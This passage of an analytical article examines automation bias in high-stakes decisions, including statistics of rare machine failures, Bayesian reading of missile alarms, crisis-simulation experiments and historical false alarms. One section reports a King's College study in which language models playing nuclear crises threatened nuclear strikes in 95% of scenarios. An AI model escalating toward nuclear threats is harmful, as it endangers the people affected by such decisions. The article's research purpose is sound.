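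Researchers also cite the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues as evidence of a first-failure effect, although its 18 participants can have supplied only a few first failures. Christopher Wickens and another group of colleagues (2015) designed an experiment around the first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated plant with an aid that was right several times in a row and then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Accuracy fell much more when the diagnosis was wrong than when it was missing. Because the experiment included an unaided group, it shows that a first failure can reduce accuracy, but it does not show that a second failure would have done less harm.

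Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) found no sign of the effect in pilots using displays that predicted the movements of nearby aircraft. Whether it appears may depend on what people expect. People who already believe that a machine makes mistakes learn little from its first one, but a general warning alone may not keep them from being surprised.

How long people stay wary after a machine's error matters as much as whether they become wary at all. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that trust fell after a fault and then recovered slowly. When an experimenter plants an error every few minutes, trust has no time to recover between errors, but at work, where errors are rarer, it may recover completely.

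The AutoCAMS students kept checking the aid even as their trust in it recovered, but the observations covered only a couple of hours. They do not show whether one error would still make people careful a year later.

An employer could repeat the lesson by planting errors at work. Airport security does something similar, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners who spot one that it was a test. Screeners probably need the help, since *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that they miss rare targets too.

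Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a T among shapes like the letter L. One display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays and told them the right answer after each one, and false alarms did not increase. Several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

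When students searched for both a T and an O, the extra displays mainly improved their performance on the letter that appeared in them most often. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more often at items resembling that letter but did not examine more items overall. Similarly, experience with unreported faults did not prepare the AutoCAMS students for wrong diagnoses. An employer who planted errors would therefore have to know which errors the machine was likely to make, but very rare errors are often unforeseen.

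### How many cases it takes

Each person has only one first failure, so an experiment on first failures gets one observation from each participant. If 18 of 24 people followed a machine's first piece of wrong advice, the observed rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 88%. These numbers are similar to those in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, where 17 of 23 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 290 people, and a comparison with unaided people would take hundreds more.

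Recruiting fewer people and giving each of them 20 errors would not solve the problem. The average would be precise, but 19 of each person's 20 errors would come after the first failure.

Outside the laboratory, simply establishing that failures are rare takes many cases. Suppose that a machine has made *n* decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and failures occur independently, the chance of such a run is

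(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. A buyer therefore needs about 3,000 decisions without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the buyer needs about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the number needed for the 1 in 1,000 rate rises to about 4,700.

Someone also has to establish the right answer in each of those cases without relying on the machine. The count starts again if the supplier changes the machine in a way that could affect its errors. Failures are also often not independent. The software fault in Allegheny County, for example, gave many families wrong scores for the same reason. A machine can make 3,000 correct decisions and then fail repeatedly when a new kind of case arrives.

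All this measures only the machine. Studying how people respond to its failures takes far more cases, because only the cases where it fails can be used. If the machine fails once in 1,000 decisions, a hospital would need about 100,000 decisions to observe 100 failures. It would also need to know what doctors would have decided in those 100 cases without the machine.

Screening programmes already have this difficulty when they assess individual doctors. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) examined an American practice in which one year of data was enough to judge how often each radiologist recalled women for further tests, but not how many cancers each one detected. At five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a radiologist who reads 2,000 a year sees about ten cancers. A program that marks 90% of them would miss about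 one a year. The radiologist would need about two decades to meet 20 of these misses, and the clinic would surely replace the program before then.

A hospital can pool the records of many doctors to get an average sooner, as Lehman and colleagues did with 271 radiologists. But the average does not show which doctors catch the machine's errors.

### Fewer missed failures despite worse detection

As a machine becomes more reliable, people can miss fewer of its failures in total even if they detect a smaller share of them. The table compares two machines over 10,000 events. The first uses roughly the figures from the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, and the second is hypothetical.

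| Failure rate | Failures | Share that people detect | Failures that people miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,200 | one third | 800 |
| 0.1% | 10 | one tenth | 9 |

People detect the second machine's failures less than a third as often as the first's, but they miss nine failures instead of 800. Even if they detected none, they would miss only ten. Using the less reliable first machine to keep people alert would do more harm, unless each missed failure of the second machine did about 90 times as much harm as one of the first's.

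A small gain is also enough to justify the second machine over having no machine at all. In the formula for the net effect, *L* applies to only 0.1% of cases, so even at its maximum of 100 points it lowers average accuracy by just 0.1 points. A gain when the machine is right (*G*) of slightly more than 0.1 points outweighs that. If an error on a case where the machine is wrong is ten times as serious as any other error, *G* has to be about one point. That gain could be impossible in a job that people already do almost perfectly by themselves.

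Poor detection matters more when a designer counts on the person as a safeguard. Suppose the designer of the second machine assumes that operators will catch nine failures in ten, because volunteers did so in a test with frequent failures. The designer then expects one missed failure in 10,000 events. If operators at work catch only one failure in ten, they will miss nine in the same number of events. The whole system then fails nine times as often as the designer expected, even though the machine is as reliable as claimed.

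## Single high-stakes decisions with no record of outcomes

A designer who overestimates how many of a machine's failures operators will catch can find out later by counting the ones they missed. Some decisions can't be checked this way. An officer at a warning centre may have only minutes to decide whether to report a missile alarm as an attack. A president may have to decide whether to strike first when an AI system rates an enemy attack as likely, and a health minister whether to close the borders when a computer model forecasts a disaster from a new virus. Each may face the choice only once and never learn whether they chose well.

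To estimate the loss when wrong (*L*) and how it changes with experience, an experimenter needs the right answer to each case, people's unaided accuracy on the same cases, the machine's reliability, and repeated trials with feedback. The table shows what is available for each of these decisions.

| Needed for an estimate | Missile alarm | Striking first | Closing the borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answer | Only if people wait to see whether missiles land | No | No |
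| Unaided accuracy | Only in exercises | Only in exercises | Only in exercises |
| Machine's reliability | A record of false alarms, but of no attacks | No record | No record for this virus |
| Repeated trials with feedback | False alarms only | No | No |

Judging the missile alarm comes closest to a laboratory task. Warning satellites can observe test launches, so their operators can check how well the sensors detect a rocket. But no country has launched a nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows how the whole system, including its staff, would respond to one.

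If the president strikes first, nobody will find out what the enemy would have done. If the president waits and no attack comes, the AI system may have been wrong, or the enemy may have changed its mind. Outcomes are also missing for the closed calls at the child-welfare hotline, but a county could investigate a sample of those calls.

Unaided accuracy is also hard to define here. An officer without sensors cannot see a missile, so the useful comparison is with an officer who has the sensor readings but not the machine's advice.

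### What a missile alarm implies

Suppose that a warning system has a 99% chance of raising an alarm on a day when an attack is under way, and a 0.1% chance on any other day. That would mean a false alarm roughly every three years. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. If the prior is *p*, Bayes' rule gives

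chance of an attack after an alarm = 0.99 × *p* / (0.99 × *p* + 0.001 × (1 − *p*))

If the prior probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm implies about a 1% chance of an attack. Over 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 of which would set off the alarm, and about 100,000 false alarms. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same alarm implies about a 50% chance of an attack.

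A second warning system could help a great deal. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical second system that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's.

| Prior chance of an attack | After one alarm | If the second system also raises an alarm | If the second system stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

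The second system adds little if it uses the same faulty software as the first or misreads the same cloud, because both alarms then have the same cause.

No data can settle which prior is right. Since about 1960, when long-range missiles entered service, about 24,000 days have passed without a nuclear attack. The same calculation as for a machine that has never failed puts the daily chance of an attack below about 1 in 8,000, with 95% confidence. At exactly 1 in 8,000, an alarm would imply an 11% chance of an attack, but the record fits any lower value equally well. The calculation also treats every day alike, so the officer or the president has to judge how much more dangerous a day in the middle of a crisis is than an ordinary one.

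The reliability of the machine's alarms is therefore unknown too. It is 1% with one prior and 50% with the other, so nobody can tell whether it is above the break-even point. Two officers with different priors could reach different conclusions from the same alarm without either showing automation bias.

### Which steps carry over

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of experts such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice with prompt feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor sign of whether an intuition is right.

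A radar operator can meet both conditions when telling an aircraft from a flock of birds, but no president has had the practice needed to recognise a government that is about to launch missiles. The same crisis can require skills that staff have and judgements that nobody has had the chance to learn, and a person may feel equally sure of both. Not all the steps by which wrong advice lowers accuracy depend on such practice, so some may carry over to rare decisions more than others.

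The warning officer should be much more likely than the president to stop paying close attention. The officer spends long shifts watching for something that almost never happens, in conditions close to those of the monitoring experiments. The president gets involved after the alarm has sounded and is unlikely to be thinking about anything else.

Outside the laboratory, people may skip checks because they can't make them in time. AutoCAMS students could open a few readings within seconds, but a president can't inspect satellite data and has to rely on staff to do it. If nobody has time to look, people will follow a wrong alarm without neglecting any check they could have made. This isn't strictly a commission error, because no other available information shows the mistake. Training people to trust the machine less would not help them find it.

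Discounting the evidence seems the problem most likely to carry over, and it may become worse. A reading of nitrogen flow is either normal or too low, but troop movements can look like preparations for attack or for defence. Someone who has accepted the machine's assessment can interpret almost any ambiguous evidence to fit it. Existing beliefs may also affect whether people trust the machine. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a crisis-simulation workshop where participants trusted AI when it supported what they already believed and dismissed it when it did not. If so, wrong advice would do the most harm when leaders already lean towards the same mistake.

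People can hardly learn from failures when a decision comes only once. An officer may see false alarms and become more careful, but the president has no earlier wrong assessment to learn from. Exercises would have to provide the protection that early failures gave the AutoCAMS students.

### Three views of the laboratory results

Some people would treat the accuracy losses measured in the laboratory as a lower bound on the losses in real high-stakes decisions. In most experiments the right answer was on the screen, participants knew that the machine could fail, and mistakes had no serious consequences. If people follow a machine even when clear readings contradict it, they should follow it more readily when the evidence is vague and time is short. Tao adds in *AI-nuclear integration* that officials may have had months or years of good experience with a system, and that the system may weigh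 thousands of indicators that no person could review.

That argument is strong for how often people would follow wrong advice but weaker for *L*, because vague evidence also makes unaided people less accurate. They may therefore have as little accuracy to lose as the physicians in the skin experiment.

Others would say that laboratory results overstate the loss of accuracy in real decisions. Trained staff at a warning centre can make at least some of the checks that a student in an experiment cannot, such as telephoning a radar station, asking a colleague or waiting for a second satellite. If a second system detects no attack, the chance of attack can fall from 50% to 1%. Leaders also have strong reasons to be careful before starting a nuclear war. Tao cites research suggesting that senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

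However, these protections can fail together. Sensors may share software, and staff may not speak up. Pogrebna and Paul report that participants thought that hierarchical cultures could silence dissent and that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than the data did. If everyone in the room sees the machine's assessment at the same time, ten advisers may offer little more independent judgement than one.

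The remaining view is that researchers cannot infer an error rate for single high-stakes decisions and can only test the steps that lead to the error. The AutoCAMS experiments support this view because their error rates differed widely even among similar students. There is therefore little reason to expect any of those rates to apply to a president's decisions.

This last view is the most convincing, because the other two depend on the combined effect of several influences, some harmful and some protective, that nobody has measured together. But a government still has to decide whether to install the machine, even if it cannot estimate the harm, which could be large.

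### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Military experiments can show whether the steps occur in tasks closer to these decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, journal version 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. On most trials, they then received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

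Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people rely on AI too much.

But people can change a wrong answer to a right one as well as the reverse, so the rate measures how much the advice influenced them, not how much it reduced their accuracy. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. In practice rounds without a time limit, they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, when guessing between two answers would have given 2.5.

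Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin later gave the same task to the West Point cadets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, they compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were under 26 and had attended university. They analysed only the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592) for the public sample.

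Both percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

Participants counted as following wrong advice only if they switched to it, so anyone counted must have answered correctly at first. *L* was therefore at most about 8 points for the cadets and 18 for the public, and would be lower if some people switched from a wrong answer to the right one despite the advice.

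The cadets did better relative to the public than the comparison first suggests. They had more accuracy to lose, because they got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). This information hardly affected how often the public changed their answers. However, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar.

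The experiment also appears to show that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis covered only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. Yet the number of trials is about what all the easier pictures with AI advice would produce. If the analysis included all of those trials, people whose first answer was correct, and who kept it when the AI agreed, would be counted as rejecting the advice.

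Even a perfect version of this experiment would differ greatly from a crisis. The pictures contained the answer, and a mistake harmed nobody. Participants had a few seconds to decide about one object, as a junior operator might, whereas national leaders have to judge another government's intentions from evidence that may support several explanations. The result is still evidence against the claim that military people are bound to do worse than the public, at least when they have enough information to find the machine's mistake.

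### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

The aircraft task forced participants to choose between two answers, but in a crisis the best response is often to admit uncertainty and wait for more information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested how wrong advice affects whether people admit uncertainty.

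Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. Several stronger models got most of the questions right, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong answers but not how often current AI systems give them.

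In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI gave the right answer 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2%, so *L* was about 18 points. In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

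In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows the results for participants who gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

| Response | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 14% |
| Declined | 39% | 7% |
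| Wrong | 34% | 79% |

Accuracy fell by 13 points, but wrong answers rose by 45. *L* does not capture most of this harm because it counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer as equally bad. The difference matters greatly for a missile alarm, because an officer can still change their mind after waiting but not after setting off a retaliation.

The money helped a little. Without it, participants with AI in the same experiment declined only 1% of the time and were right 7% of the time. This somewhat supports the view that higher stakes would make people more careful. But we can't tell from a ten-cent stake how much more careful people would be in a nuclear crisis, where they may also feel that doing nothing is dangerous.

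Participants were given no evidence that contradicted the AI, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up. No group received the same wrong answers from a person, so the effect may not be specific to AI. It is also unclear whether people would stop admitting ignorance as often if the machine were usually right, though they would have more reason to.

### Wrong advice in simulated crises

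In an undergraduate thesis, Tao tested a closer imitation of a missile warning. The 113 participants read five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean attack and decided whether to strike first. Some also received an assessment they believed came from an AI system.

In the last scenario, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the supposed AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike. One group had no AI, and another had already seen the AI make an obvious mistake.

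| Group | Launched a strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed in an earlier scenario | 9.1% |

If waiting was the right decision, *L* was about 23 percentage points for the AI without an earlier failure. The percentages are consistent with counts of 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the true loss could be anywhere from a few points to about 40.

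The AI's assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could see, so it gave them no new information. The result is therefore clearer evidence of automation bias than the same result in a real crisis would be. If a real system had access to thousands of other indicators, an official might reasonably suspect that it had detected something important.

The size of the AI's estimate probably mattered too. Across all the scenarios, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. Anyone who accepted the AI's estimate of 67% was therefore past that point without the AI having to persuade them that striking first was a good idea.

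The benefit of an earlier failure is consistent with the AutoCAMS results, but participants learned the true outcome after each of the first four scenarios. Real leaders would not get that feedback. Most participants also reported no relevant expertise, and no group received the same assessment from a human analyst.

Pogrebna and Paul describe a 2026 simulation at a workshop organised by the European Leadership Network, where groups played through the same crisis three times. The first round had no new technologies, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also added AI warnings about points where bias might enter. Some participants said that the AI gave them confidence, while others complained that they did not know what it was trying to optimise. The workshop produced ideas rather than measurements, and because every group played the rounds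 in the same order, any change could also have come from practice.

In the other simulation, the AI systems made the decisions themselves. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the opposing sides in nuclear crises. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios, according to the university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). That figure covers threats, not launches, and no person was deciding whether to take the models' advice.

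The study is still relevant to what machine errors might look like. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the paper on this simulation, reports systematic differences between the models and describes GPT's "optimism bias". If a government's advisory systems all used models with the same tendency, their mistakes would not be independent, and agreement between them would be much weaker evidence than the second alarm in the Bayes example.

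### False alarms and shootdowns

Real cases have the stress and the stakes that experiments lack. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and within minutes judged the alarm false. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines before staff again found nothing on the sensors.

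In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he doubted the warning because he thought the United States would not attack with only five missiles, and because he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

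Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles can be expressed with Bayes' rule. To use invented numbers, suppose one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing so few missiles would then lower a 50% chance of an attack to about 4%. The same reasoning would have misled the officers in 1979, because an exercise attack is meant to look realistic. They discovered the error by checking the sensors.

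Petrov's other reason may be harder to repeat, because an officer whose system has worked perfectly for 20 years has less cause to doubt it than he had. In Tao's simulation, too, people resisted the false assessment mainly when they had seen the AI fail.

These alarms show that trained people can reject a false warning under extreme pressure, but there are too few alarms to show how reliably they do so. Even if all four count as separate tests, four correct rejections are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 53%. The two alarms in June 1980 hardly count as separate tests, because they had the same cause.

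The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. Their ship carried AEGIS, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar. CSET reports that AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship the year before.

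According to CSET, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which shares an author with the CSET paper, calls the case algorithm aversion and says the crew rejected the system's output. A clearer display might have prevented the mistake if the crew misread it in the stress of the battle. If they understood the display but did not believe it, they needed better reasons to trust the system.

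CSET also quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if it did not identify itself correctly and time was short. The manual is an example of how an organisation can decide in advance what its staff should do when they are uncertain. It dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units with Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. CSET notes that in some of that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents, a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target. Army guidance made automatic engagement the normal setting, and critics said training relied on rote drills. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust it.

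The shootdowns therefore look like commission errors, but a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays, the software and the way the Army used the system. Like the two aircraft accidents, these incidents cannot show how often people make such errors.

The Navy gave people more of the decision with AEGIS than the Army did with Patriot, and both services killed people they had not meant to attack. Comparing the two systems does not show which policy was better. A fair comparison would require knowing how many aircraft each system tracked and how difficult they were to identify.

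### Tests that need no outcomes

A government can learn a lot about its staff before a crisis by running exercises, in which the designers know which warnings are false because they planted them. The designers can include several kinds of fault, such as a false alarm, a missed launch and a wrong assessment of the enemy's intentions, because practice with one kind may not help with another.

Some teams should get the raw sensor data without the machine's verdict. The difference between their decisions and those of the teams with the machine gives *L* for that exercise. If the difference were as large as in Tao's results (31% against 9%), the organisers would need about 50 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A service with only a few crews would have to give each crew several scenarios, and the later ones would no longer measure the response to a first failure.

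Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) says researchers want organisations to evaluate people and algorithms together, while the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly. Testing the algorithm alone, or testing people only with good advice, would miss the errors that users fail to catch.

When an experiment asks teams to judge an enemy's intentions, even its designers may disagree about the right answer. They can still measure how the machine's advice affects decisions by giving every team the same evidence and having the machine advise half of them to strike and the other half to wait. If 40% of the teams advised to strike do so, and 10% of those advised to wait also strike, the advice to strike rather than wait raised the share of teams that struck by 30 percentage points.

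The designers can also check whether people draw the right conclusion from an alarm, even though nobody knows the true prior. They could tell a team to assume a prior of 1 in 1,000 and give it the hit and false-alarm rates from the Bayes example. A team that then puts the chance of an attack at 95% has overrated the alarm, because the figures imply about 50%.

The people running the exercise should record which sensor readings participants opened and whom they called before deciding, as the AutoCAMS logs did, and ask them afterwards what they saw. They should also record whether any participant said they did not know. The machine could make that easier to say by listing waiting among the options. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, in which more people chose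 not to launch when the list explicitly included that option. A machine that leaves waiting off its list could therefore push people towards a strike without stating anything false.

Staff who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would on a routine shift, so exercise results would not show the error rate in a real crisis. Surprise tests would be more realistic but also more dangerous. The 1979 false alarm began when exercise data reached the live displays.
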